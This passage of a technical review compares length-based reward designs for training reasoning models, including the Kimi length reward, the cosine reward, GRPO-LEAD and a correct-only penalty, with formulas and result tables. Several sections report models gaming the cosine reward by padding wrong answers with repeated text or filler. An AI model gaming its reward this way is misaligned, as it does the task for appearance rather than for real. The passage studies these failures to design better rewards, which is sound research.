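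The model from the reinforcement-learning phase scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens per response. The Kimi Team concludes that this method used tokens most efficiently. They show the other three methods only as points on a chart of accuracy against length, without exact values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the methods, because they applied shortest-correct sampling to the merged model instead of testing the sampling on its own.

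The short version of Kimi k1.5 lost accuracy mainly on hard questions. It scored about 17 points below Moonshot's long-thinking version on AIME (60.8% versus 77.5%), but less than 2 points below it on MATH-500, an easier test (94.6% versus 96.2%). The long-thinking version may not be the checkpoint from which the shortening phase began. Shortening responses further lowered accuracy even on MATH-500, where Moonshot's model with the shortest responses scored 88.2%.

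These results don't isolate the effect of the length reward. Moonshot did not report a run with the lower limit but without the length reward, and a lower limit alone can shorten responses a lot, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### What happens if the reward starts immediately

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the early start that Moonshot had avoided. In *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with Moonshot's length reward switched on from the first step. They tried weights of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and report that responses quickly became very short and performance suffered. In their main comparison, which used a weight of 1, the model reached 9% accuracy on the puzzles with responses of 33 tokens, while the same training without a length term reached 79%. On mathematics, accuracy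 fell to about 0% and responses to 8 or 9 tokens.

This collapse is far worse than the slowdown Moonshot described, and the update rule may explain part of the difference. The mathematics runs used GRPO, in which the weight cancels out in groups where every answer is wrong. The logic runs used REINFORCE++, a related method that also rescales advantages, but over a whole batch of questions. Neither matches Moonshot's update, so the experiments don't show that Moonshot's training would have collapsed.

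Yuan and colleagues also measured how varied the model's responses were when trained with a weight of 0.1. Every 50 steps during one pass through the training data, they averaged a score for variety in wording and one for variety in sentence structure. Variety declined gradually. They attribute this partly to the penalty on wrong responses, which discourages long exploratory attempts, and partly to the formula consistently favoring the shortest response in the group. Less variety is a problem early in training because a successful strategy can only be reinforced after the model has tried it.

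Their alternative, Short-RL, applies the length term only to right responses and adds two further conditions. It preserved diversity, but that comparison changed more than the treatment of wrong responses. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds the conditions one at a time. Restricting the length term to right responses was enough to avoid the most severe collapse, which suggests that the length penalty on wrong responses was an important cause. However, this step also changes how the shortest and longest lengths are measured, using right responses only.

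*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that adding a length term to the correctness reward lowered accuracy-based reward at every weight tested, while multiplying the two let accuracy-based reward keep improving. If wrong responses score 0, multiplication leaves them at 0 whatever their length, so it resembles a length penalty applied only to correct responses.

Moonshot's reward did much better when Yuan and colleagues added it in a second stage, after first training models without a length term. They did this for the logic puzzles and for three published recipes for training on mathematics.

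| Training recipe | Accuracy without length reward | Accuracy with late length reward | Tokens without length reward | Tokens with late length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL (puzzles) | 79% | 82% | 2,632 | 763 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2% | 46.8% | 3,072 | 1,678 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0% | 43.3% | 840 | 621 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2% | 42.8% | 791 | 601 |

Responses became 24% to 71% shorter, and average accuracy on mathematics barely changed. The small gains may come from the additional training in the second stage. The largest drop on a single mathematics test was on AIME 2024 under DeepScaleR, from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one question on the 30-question exam. These results support Moonshot's decision to delay the length penalty, and they show that penalizing long wrong responses need not be harmful once a model can solve many of the questions.

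The remaining objection is that a late length reward saves no tokens in the first stage of training, even though it shortens the finished model's responses. On the logic puzzles, responses in that stage averaged 1,477 tokens, the same as in training with no length reward.

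## The cosine reward: short right answers, long wrong answers

Moonshot's formula lowers the reward for long wrong responses. In February 2025, Yeo, Tong and colleagues proposed the opposite in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. Their reward penalizes long wrong responses less than short ones, so that the model keeps thinking about questions it can't yet solve. This removes the reward for guessing early, but it also rewards padding a response with useless text.

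### Responses that outgrew the limit

Yeo and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to imitate long chains of thought from a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and no length term. Each model had room for 16,384 tokens, with up to 2,048 for the question and 14,336 for the response.

Both models wrote longer and longer responses until many hit the length limit. A response cut off at the limit has no final answer and gets no reward, so accuracy fell, at one point to nearly zero. The limit did act as a crude length penalty, since the share of responses that exceeded it leveled off before reaching 100%, but only after the model was already failing to finish some of its answers.

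To control this growth without discouraging thought on hard questions, Yeo and colleagues set three rules for the reward:

- A right response always earns more than a wrong one.
- Among right responses, shorter ones earn more.
- Among wrong responses, longer ones earn more.

### The formula

The reward follows half a cosine wave, which changes slowly near both ends and fastest in the middle. For a response of length $\ell$ and a maximum length $L$, it is

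$$R = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi \ell}{L}\right),$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at zero length and $r_L$ is the value it approaches at the limit. By default, a right response starts at +2 and falls to +1, while a wrong one starts at −10 and rises to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10.

Yeo and colleagues printed the formula with $r_0$ and $r_L$ swapped, which would reward long right responses and short wrong ones, contradicting two of their three rules. The conference version, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which lists the same first author under a different name, repeats the error. The experiments almost certainly used the form above. When the researchers set $r_0 = 0$ and $r_L = 10$ for right answers, responses grew sharply longer, as expected if $r_L$ is the reward for long responses.

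The next table applies the default values to the six responses used earlier, with $L = 14{,}336$. Yeo and colleagues trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of with a group average. The table includes GRPO advantages for comparison with the other designs.

| Response | Length in tokens | Checker | Cosine reward | GRPO advantage |
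|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1 | 1.95 | +1.01 |
| B | 2,500 | 1 | 1.93 | +1.00 |
| C | 4,000 | 1 | 1.82 | +0.98 |
| D | 2,800 | 0 | −9.09 | −1.06 |
| E | 3,200 | 0 | −8.82 | −1.01 |
| F | 3,800 | 0 | −8.36 | −0.93 |

Response C is twice as long as A, but its reward is only 0.13 lower, while the gap between right and wrong responses is more than 10. C's advantage is therefore almost the same as A's, whereas Moonshot's formula at a weight of 1 left C barely above the group average. The cosine reward penalizes length very little in right responses. Its main effect is to reward length in wrong ones, where F's 1,000 extra tokens raise its reward 0.72 above D's. At any given length, an extra token adds ten times as much to a wrong response's reward as it subtracts from a right one's.

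The maximum length also affects how much each token changes the reward. Yeo and colleagues compared total windows of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the 8,000-token window worked best. They suggest that models need more training to use a longer window. But halving the window also made the reward curve more than twice as steep, so the comparison changed both the window size and the steepness.

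### How sure the model must be before it stops

Suppose a response has probability $p$ of being right. Write $s$ for $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos(\pi\ell/L))$, which falls from 1 at zero length to 0 at the limit. With the default values, a right response earns $1+s$ and a wrong one $-10s$, so the average reward is

$$p\,(1+s) - 10\,(1-p)\,s = p + s\,(11p - 10).$$

If writing more doesn't change $p$, the best length depends only on the sign of $11p - 10$. The model does best by answering immediately when $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%, and by writing as much as possible without reaching the limit when $p$ is below that. At $p = 0.5$, its average reward is −4 if it answers immediately and almost +0.5 if it first fills nearly all the available space with any text.

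This solves the problem of early guessing. The table uses the two questions from the earlier stopping calculation, in which 10,000 tokens of thinking raise the chance of a right answer from 2% to 40% on a hard open question and from 25% to 45% on a question with four options.

| Question | Guess at once | Pad for 10,000 tokens, then guess | Think for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, open | −9.76 | −2.03 | −0.77 |
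| Four options | −7.00 | −1.27 | −0.61 |

Thinking gets far more reward than guessing on both questions, including the multiple-choice one, where even a correct-only penalty favored the guess. But most of that gain comes from length alone, since padding captures 86% of it on the open question and 90% on the multiple-choice question. A model that hasn't learned how to solve a question can therefore get most of the reward by writing more.

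Yeo and colleagues also varied the endpoints. The table below shows their results and, for each setting, the confidence needed for an immediate answer to have a positive average reward and the confidence needed for it to earn more than padding.

| Right responses | Wrong responses | Immediate answer averages above 0 | Immediate answer beats padding | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rising to 10 | 0 throughout | Never | Never | Explosive growth |
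| 6 falling to 5 | −10 rising to 0 | Above 62.5% | Above 91% | Longer than in the next row |
| 10 falling to 9 | −10 rising to 0 | Above 50% | Above 91% | Shorter than in the row above |

They found that responses were longer when the reward for right answers was lower relative to the reward for wrong ones. They interpret this as learned risk aversion, in which the ratio of the two rewards determines how confident the model must be for stopping to have a positive expected value. This interpretation matches the thresholds of 62.5% and 50%.

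But the expected reward for stopping should be compared with the expected reward for continuing, not with zero. That comparison gives a threshold of 91% in both settings, because the threshold depends only on how much each reward curve changes between its endpoints. If more thinking does raise the chance of being right, the setting with the larger reward for right answers should produce longer responses, but it produced shorter ones. Rescaling is a more likely explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it. Reinforcement-learning software usually rescales rewards or advantages. When right answers receive a reward of 10, the rewards in a batch are more spread out, so the same length term for wrong responses has less effect after rescaling.

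### Padding on hard questions

With enough training, the model began to pad its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that it explored fewer approaches. The problem was worse when training accuracy was low, as expected from the formula, since the reward for padding is proportional to $10 - 11p$ and so is largest when $p$ is small.

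*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports similar gaming with a reward that favored longer responses whether they were right or wrong. It also describes a bonus for particular reasoning actions, capped to stop the model from learning only to produce the associated keywords.

With GRPO, the pressure to pad wrong responses would be hard to reduce. In a group of three wrong responses with 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens, the cosine reward gives advantages of −1.12, −0.19 and +1.31, roughly the reverse of what an unconditioned penalty gives. In Swift, an open-source training library, the default cosine reward for wrong responses rises from −0.5 to 0 instead of from −10 to 0. Although this range is 20 times smaller, the advantages in this group would be the same, because the size of the length term again cancels out.

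### The repetition penalty

To counter the padding, Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated text. When a sequence of 40 consecutive tokens has already appeared in the response, each token in the repeated copy gets a reward of −0.05.

The penalty for repeating 1,000 tokens totals about 50, whereas 1,000 extra tokens can add at most about 1.1 to a wrong response's cosine reward. But the penalty applies only to exact copies, so changing one token in every 40 is enough to avoid it. It also wouldn't penalize the coherent but useless text that the model in Dong and colleagues' experiment wrote to reach a length target.

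The researchers found that the repetition penalty worked best when it fell mainly on the repeated tokens instead of lowering the reward of the whole response, and they controlled this with a discount factor. Their version of PPO credits each token with later rewards and penalties, multiplied by the factor once for every token in between. With a factor of 1, a token at the start of the response receives the full penalty for a repetition thousands of tokens later. With a factor of 0.99, a token 500 positions before the repetition receives less than 1% of the penalty, so the model gets clearer information about what to avoid.

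The reward for a right answer, by contrast, needs to reach early tokens, because early steps may have made the answer possible. With a discount factor of 0.999, a token 5,000 positions before the end gets less than 1% of the credit. The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy across four benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, TheoremQA (university-level science and mathematics) and a 1,000-question sample of MMLU-Pro (academic exam questions).

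| Discount on the cosine reward | Discount on the repetition penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 26.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.2% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 31.3% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 29.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 26.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 22.3% |

The evidence for localizing the repetition penalty is weak. A discount factor of 0.999 beat no discount by about 1 point, but 0.99 did slightly worse than no discount. The evidence against discounting the cosine reward is much stronger, because discounting it eliminated the gain from reinforcement learning.

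This experiment also casts doubt on using the frequency of "alternatively" to measure exploration. When the researchers discounted the cosine reward more heavily, the model used the word more often and scored worse. It was abandoning approaches that didn't lead to an answer quickly. So even if a fall in the count may reflect padding, as Yeo and colleagues argue, a rise isn't necessarily an improvement.

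For the 8-billion-parameter model, Yeo and colleagues report that the repetition penalty improved benchmark scores and shortened responses, but they show the comparison only as charts. Yang and colleagues give exact figures for a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, which they trained without first having it imitate long chains of thought. These are its scores after 80 training steps:

| Benchmark | Right-or-wrong reward | Cosine reward | Cosine reward with repetition penalty |
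|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9% | 20.4% | 20.6% |
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| TheoremQA | 36.6% | 38.0% | 39.1% |
| MMLU-Pro sample | 47.1% | 47.1% | 45.5% |
| Average | 45.1% | 46.9% | 46.8% |

The cosine reward improved the average by almost 2 points, and the repetition penalty made essentially no difference. This may be because this model was right much more often and so had less to gain from padding, or because 80 steps were too few for the gaming to develop. The table doesn't give response lengths, so it doesn't show whether the penalty reduced token use.

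### A flat penalty for wrong answers

A simpler way to discourage guessing is to give every wrong response the same negative reward, whatever its length. This avoids the incentive to pad, because a longer wrong answer earns no more than a short one. Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, combined a flat penalty with a length term for right responses only:

$$R = \begin{cases} e^{-\alpha z} & \text{if right,} \\ -1 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

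Here $z$ is how many standard deviations longer a response is than the average right response in its group, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. In the six-response example, A, B and C get rewards of 1.05, 1.02 and 0.93, and the three wrong responses get −1 each.

Zhang and Zuo added the flat penalty because, in training with rewards of 0 and 1, the model's average accuracy rose but the share of questions it got right on every attempt tended to fall. This happened even without a length term, and adding one made the share fall faster. Their explanation is that the model learns to guess when space is limited, because a guess might earn a reward while an unfinished response earns nothing.

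They support the −1 with a short calculation. For a right response of average length, $e^{-\alpha z}$ is about 1, so the average reward is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 50%. More generally, if wrong answers cost $w$ and right ones earn 1, the break-even point is $w/(1+w)$, so a penalty of 3 would raise it to 75%.

This threshold only affects behavior if the model has an alternative that earns 0, such as saying that it doesn't know, and the formula has no such option. If an unfinished response counts as wrong, as it usually does, it also earns −1, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right is better than reaching the length limit, because it earns −0.96 on average.

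Under GRPO, the flat penalty of −1 also has exactly the same effect as keeping wrong responses at 0 and halving the strength of the length term. This is because adding 1 to every reward and halving the result changes nothing under GRPO, and it turns the formula into 0 for wrong responses and $(1 + e^{-\alpha z})/2$ for right ones.

Penalizing wrong answers can still reduce early guessing. On the four-option question, with a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens on correct answers only, guessing earned an average reward of 0.25 and thinking earned 0.225. If wrong answers score −1, the averages become −0.50 for guessing and −0.325 for thinking, so thinking is better. Halving the length penalty instead would also have favored thinking.

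Zhang and Zuo's results fit this interpretation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and added the parts of their method one at a time. The second part gives more weight to right answers on hard questions and to wrong answers on easy ones.

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.1% | 6,990 | 29.2% | 7,113 |
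| GRPO with length term | 43.8% | 5,275 | 30.8% | 5,210 |
| Plus weighting by difficulty | 45.8% | 5,323 | 32.5% | 5,437 |
| Plus −1 for wrong responses | 47.0% | 6,104 | 34.5% | 6,308 |

The flat penalty raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points and made responses about 15% longer. A weaker length term would also do this, but Zhang and Zuo attribute the extra length to the model becoming more careful. They didn't report a run with half the value of $\alpha$ and no flat penalty, which would test the two explanations. They also left plain GRPO out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how much the length term itself raised or lowered accuracy.

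With a 14-billion-parameter model, the final version of GRPO-LEAD scored 65.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.9% on AIME 2025, using 8,267 and 8,668 tokens. Zhang and Zuo compare it with Light-R1-14B-DS, which was built on the same base model but trained with a cosine reward. Light-R1-14B-DS scored 64.1% and 50.5%, using 9,571 and 10,194 tokens, slightly more tokens than the base model used.

GRPO-LEAD therefore looks better on both accuracy and length, but the two projects also used different training data and different fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The last stage of GRPO-LEAD's training replaced the length term with a −1.5 penalty for repeated sequences, so the final scores don't come from the formula alone. The design was also less stable than these results suggest, as its training collapsed in a later comparison.

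### What later users of the cosine reward found

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe training a 32-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions. They first penalized overlong responses, which cut the average length from 1,428 tokens to 245 before it recovered to 465. Some of the short responses were poorly written and contained apparent fabrications. Adly and colleagues then switched to a cosine reward, and responses gradually grew longer. They saw this as a sign of more thorough reasoning, but they also found the model repeating phrases to raise its score.

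Adly and colleagues added a repetition penalty based on the share of three-word sequences in a response that are repeats. This is stricter than matching 40 tokens, but it applies to the whole response instead of to the repeated text. Around step 526, shortly after its first pass through the training data, the model began putting asterisks around nearly every word and adding meaningless filler. The team describes this as instability and reports that the model later recovered. The asterisks and filler could also have been another form of padding, since both add length without necessarily repeating phrases, but the team didn't test this.

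Multiple-choice questions make the results harder to interpret. Adly and colleagues note that the model could reach the right letter through faulty reasoning, and the cosine reward would then score the response as correct and give a shorter version of it a higher score. The finished model scored 2.3 points higher than before reinforcement learning on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and 0.4 points lower on MedMCQA, which relies more on factual recall. Adly and colleagues didn't isolate how much the cosine reward contributed.

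One variant rewards length even for right answers. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to match a street-level photograph to one of five satellite images. Their length reward rises from 0 to 0.5 for right responses and from −1 to 0 for wrong ones, then stays flat beyond 2,048 tokens. A separate reward covers correctness. Xu and colleagues argue that this avoids padding because a long wrong response gets no bonus. But below 2,048 tokens every response gains from being longer, and wrong ones can gain more (up to 1) than right ones (up to 0.5).

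The model nevertheless didn't pad. Its responses averaged 379 tokens, down from 1,128 before reinforcement learning, when they contained a lot of duplicated text. Accuracy rose from 23.1% to 82.4%. A 379-token response receives only about 8% of the available length reward. Xu and colleagues credit the length reward and a repetition penalty with keeping responses short, but the length reward on its own favors longer responses, so the repetition penalty probably did more. The shape of the reward curve may also have helped, because it is almost flat at short lengths and a model that writes a few hundred tokens gains little from adding a few more.

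## Arora and Zanette: penalising length only in correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give every wrong response a reward of 0 and penalise length only in correct ones. A model therefore gains nothing by shortening or padding a wrong answer, whereas the cosine reward favours longer wrong responses and Moonshot's can penalise them. Arora and Zanette's paper came out in the same month as the cosine reward and later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Nohara and colleagues call the method RLOO-LP because it adds a length penalty to RLOO.

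### The formula

The reward for a response of length $\ell$ is

$$R = c\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad z = \frac{\ell - m}{s}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the right responses to the same question. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and not the standard deviation. The strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, is at least 0 and below 1.

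Standardizing length separately for each question makes the penalty per extra token smaller on hard questions, where correct responses are long and differ by thousands of tokens. For Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of response length was about 25% of the mean on AIME 2024 and 36% on GSM8K. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a correct response of average length would therefore lose roughly 0.008 of reward for an extra thousand tokens on AIME and 0.036 on GSM8K.

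The sigmoid keeps the length penalty between 0 and $\alpha$, so a correct response always receives a reward above $1-\alpha$, which is more than any incorrect response receives. Without the sigmoid, the reward for a correct response would be $1 - \alpha z$. In a group of eight correct responses, $z$ can reach 2.65, so at $\alpha = 0.4$ the longest could receive −0.06, which is less than an incorrect response receives.

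The next table applies the formula to the six responses used earlier, with $\alpha = 0.4$. The three correct responses have a mean length of 2,833 tokens and a standard deviation of 850.

| Response | Length in tokens | Checker | $z$ | Reward | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.89 | +0.59 |
| B | 2,500 | 1 | −0.39 | 0.84 | +0.52 |
| C | 4,000 | 1 | +1.37 | 0.68 | +0.33 |
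| D | 2,800 | 0 | | 0 | −0.48 |
| E | 3,200 | 0 | | 0 | −0.48 |
| F | 3,800 | 0 | | 0 | −0.48 |

Response C keeps more than half of the +0.6 it would have without a length term, whereas Moonshot's formula at a weight of 1 left it with almost nothing. In other groups, especially those with few incorrect responses, a long correct response can still score below the average.

If only one response in a group is correct, its length equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so $z$ is undefined. Software that adds a small constant to the denominator would set $z$ to 0 and give that response $1-\alpha/2$ whatever its length. The hardest questions, which a model solves at most once in eight attempts, would then put almost no pressure on length.

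As with *ERR+*, one extreme response can hide the differences among the others. In the earlier example, where the correct responses have 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, the first three get rewards of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.85 at $\alpha = 0.4$.

### How much accuracy a shorter answer can cost

This reward can favour early guessing even when it makes the model less accurate. Suppose a model can answer a question in a short way or a long way, and produces equally many correct responses with each. Then $z$ is −1 for the short correct responses and +1 for the long ones, however many tokens separate them. At $\alpha = 0.4$ their rewards are 0.89 and 0.71, so the short way has the higher average reward if it is right at least 79% as often as the long way. With other proportions of short and long correct responses, the threshold lies between 75% and 80%. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 95%.

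By this measure, thinking is better than guessing on both questions from the stopping calculation. A guess is right 5% as often as a 10,000-token attempt on the hard open question, and 56% as often on the four-option question. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens on correct answers only, guessing was better on the four-option question, so the bounded penalty is an improvement there.

The protection is weaker when the model shortens its responses gradually, because the formula always compares them with the model's current ones. Suppose the chance of being right on the four-option question rises evenly from 25% to 45% over 10,000 tokens. Cutting from 10,000 to 7,500 tokens then lowers it from 45% to 40%, which keeps 89% of the accuracy. The next cuts, to 5,000, 2,500 and 0 tokens, keep 88%, 86% and 83%. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the formula favours every one of these cuts, so the model ends up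 guessing immediately, even though the formula would have rejected that guess in a direct comparison with the 10,000-token responses. This is an illustration, not something Arora and Zanette observed, but it is not far-fetched, since the first cut is about the size of one standard deviation on AIME.

Ling and colleagues reject standardized penalties for a related reason. They argue that standardizing makes the reward less sensitive to actual length, which makes the trade-off between length and accuracy hard to control. The first point is right, since in the two-way case saving 10 tokens earns the same reward as saving 10,000. Arora and Zanette's results give less support to the second, since every increase in $\alpha$ shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on all five tests. But $\alpha$ can't set a particular length, as Arora and Zanette acknowledge.

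### What the two propositions guarantee

Arora and Zanette prove two results about models that maximise their reward. They assume that the model can assign any probabilities to a fixed list of possible responses, separately for each question, and that every list contains at least one correct response.

The first proposition is that the best model is always correct. Correct responses get a positive reward and wrong ones get 0, so a model that sometimes gives wrong responses could raise its average reward by shifting that probability to correct ones. The second is that the best model's responses are, on average, no longer than any correct response to the same question, which means it always gives the shortest correct response.

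The published proof of the second proposition has a gap. It assumes that a lower average length guarantees a lower average penalty, which need not hold when the penalty is nonlinear in length. The result is still true for any penalty that strictly increases with length, provided that $\alpha > 0$. Among correct responses, the shortest has the highest reward, so putting all the probability on it maximises the expected reward.

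A larger problem is that the proofs assume a penalty that is a fixed function of length, while the penalty in training depends on the model's own responses. Arora and Zanette mention this difference. If a model's correct responses all had the same length, $z$ would be 0 (with the small constant in its denominator) and each would get a reward of $1-\alpha/2$, whether that length was 50 tokens or 5,000. The shortest response is therefore not the only optimum of the reward as computed in training. Training still pushes towards it, because whenever correct responses differ in length, the shorter ones get larger advantages.

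The assumptions also remove the need for a chain of thought. A reasoning model writes one because the extra text raises its chance of reaching the right answer. In the idealized setting, the model can put all its probability on a correct response directly, as if it had memorized an answer key. If the right answer is 42 and the list of responses includes one that contains only "42", that response is the optimum. The first proposition guarantees accuracy in this setting, but neither proposition guarantees that the model will still write out any reasoning.

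The propositions also do not favour a correct-only penalty over an unconditioned one. Under the same assumptions, the shortest correct response also maximises the reward $c - k\ell$, as long as $k$ times the maximum length is below 1. The two penalties behave very differently when a model is unsure of the answer, but the assumptions exclude that situation, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

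### Accuracy and length on mathematics

Arora and Zanette trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had made by training smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used 3,200 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each of the 100 training steps took 32 problems and eight responses to each, so the models saw every problem about once. A run took around 20 hours on four or eight GPUs. They repeated each setting with three random seeds. These are the averages for the larger model:

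| $\alpha$ | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3% | 12,837 | 93.2% | 4,086 | 92.0% | 1,547 |
| 0 | 54.1% | 11,800 | 92.7% | 3,416 | 92.6% | 1,271 |
| 0.05 | 51.8% | 11,328 | 91.2% | 2,976 | 90.7% | 746 |
| 0.1 | 53.0% | 10,802 | 91.0% | 2,568 | 90.3% | 528 |
| 0.2 | 52.3% | 9,410 | 89.1% | 2,121 | 87.2% | 263 |
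| 0.4 | 49.9% | 8,798 | 84.4% | 1,678 | 83.6% | 133 |

Arora and Zanette highlight the results from the runs with $\alpha = 0.1$. Token use fell by 16% on AIME, 37% on MATH500 and 65% on GSM8K, while accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. They also report that the model can use half as many tokens with less than a 5% relative loss of accuracy. The token reduction is an average of the percentage savings on five tests, so GSM8K's 83% saving at $\alpha = 0.2$ counts as much as AIME's 27%, although AIME's was nearly three times as large in tokens.

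The length penalty accounts for only part of the savings. Training with $\alpha = 0$, which has no length penalty, still produced about half of the reduction on AIME, 44% of it on MATH500 and 27% of it on GSM8K. Arora and Zanette traced this to their training software, which uses the same per-response averaging as the usual GRPO objective and so favors short correct responses. When they removed the averaging, the mean change in length across the three tests was −0.6% instead of −15%, though responses became 8% longer on AIME and 12% shorter on GSM8K. They did not report results for training with the length penalty but without the averaging.

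In the same comparison, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on AIME by only 1.1 points, which is less than the loss relative to the original model and less than the variation between seeds. On GSM8K it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, more than the loss relative to the original model, because training without a penalty had slightly improved the score.

Arora and Zanette suggest that responses shortened most on easy questions because the original model's response lengths varied more there. The shortest of eight responses to a question was on average 44% below the mean length on GSM8K and 26% below it on AIME. That spread could explain the AIME results, where even $\alpha = 0.2$ cut tokens by 27%. On GSM8K, however, responses became far shorter than the shortest ones the model had typically written before training, falling to 133 tokens at the highest setting. One would expect this,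 because the reward keeps comparing the model with its own latest responses.

The smaller model's results were less orderly, which Arora and Zanette tentatively attribute to its higher learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its token use fell from its pre-training-run level by 52% on MATH500 and 32% on AIME, while accuracy fell by 1.4 and 3 points. On GSM8K, token use rose by 12% and accuracy by 4.3 points. With $\alpha = 0.4$, accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points on all three tests.

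### Two tests outside mathematics

Both models also answered questions from CommonSenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, and Logical Deduction, in which the model works out the order of several objects from clues. Training included neither kind of question. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of tokens.

| Test and model size | Before training | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ |
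|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA, 7B | 67.0%, 727 | 66.2%, 623 | 66.2%, 524 | 65.3%, 415 |
| CommonSenseQA, 1.5B | 47.7%, 1,172 | 46.7%, 671 | 46.0%, 793 | 44.5%, 273 |
| Logical Deduction, 7B | 82.6%, 3,905 | 82.2%, 3,411 | 80.6%, 2,485 | 77.7%, 1,627 |
| Logical Deduction, 1.5B | 45.0%, 9,246 | 39.0%, 6,212 | 32.9%, 4,032 | 24.1%, 1,326 |

Accuracy on CommonSenseQA barely depended on length, so shortening the responses did little harm. On Logical Deduction, the smaller model lost almost half of its accuracy at the strongest setting, falling to 24%. That may be little better than guessing, since the questions are multiple-choice with three to seven options. The result is noisy, and some of the loss appeared even without a length term. Still, it suggests that a model trained to be brief on mathematics can also become brief on problems where it needed the extra steps.

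### Simpler ways to save tokens

Arora and Zanette compared their method with three alternatives. One was to leave the model untrained and count any response above a token limit as wrong. The other two were methods that Moonshot had also tried: imitating the shortest right response out of eight, and DPO, here with the longest right response as the one to avoid. The results for the larger model are:

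| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 16,000 tokens | 54.3% | 10,467 | 92.6% | 3,818 | 91.9% | 1,545 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 39.0% | 6,814 | 88.9% | 3,316 | 92.0% | 1,530 |
| Imitating the shortest right response | 18.3% | 5,806 | 78.2% | 1,407 | 88.1% | 427 |
| DPO | 52.3% | 13,147 | 90.8% | 3,277 | 85.9% | 506 |
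| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 53.0% | 10,802 | 91.0% | 2,568 | 90.3% | 528 |

Imitating the shortest correct responses badly hurt performance on AIME, probably because these responses are often correct by luck and the model never learns how often similar short attempts fail. Reinforcement learning does train on those failures, giving incorrect short responses negative advantages. DPO on pairs of correct responses also leaves them out. It did less harm than imitation on AIME, but saved no tokens there.

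Arora and Zanette describe the token limit as a poor alternative, which is true on the easier tests, where it saves little because few responses come near it. But on AIME, the untrained model with a limit of 16,000 tokens was at least as accurate as the trained model and used slightly fewer tokens. The length penalty's advantage at $\alpha = 0.1$ is therefore mainly on questions the model could already answer.

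Asking for shorter answers did not work either. When prompts for MATH500 questions asked for fewer than 256 tokens, the larger model wrote 3,435 on average, compared with 3,815 when the prompts allowed 4,096.

### Why the method uses RLOO

Arora and Zanette chose not to divide advantages by the standard deviation, and they tested what happens if one does. Their explanation considers a group in which every response is right and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response gets a normalized advantage of

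$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73,$$

which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. This is the all-right version of the cancellation described earlier for wrong responses.

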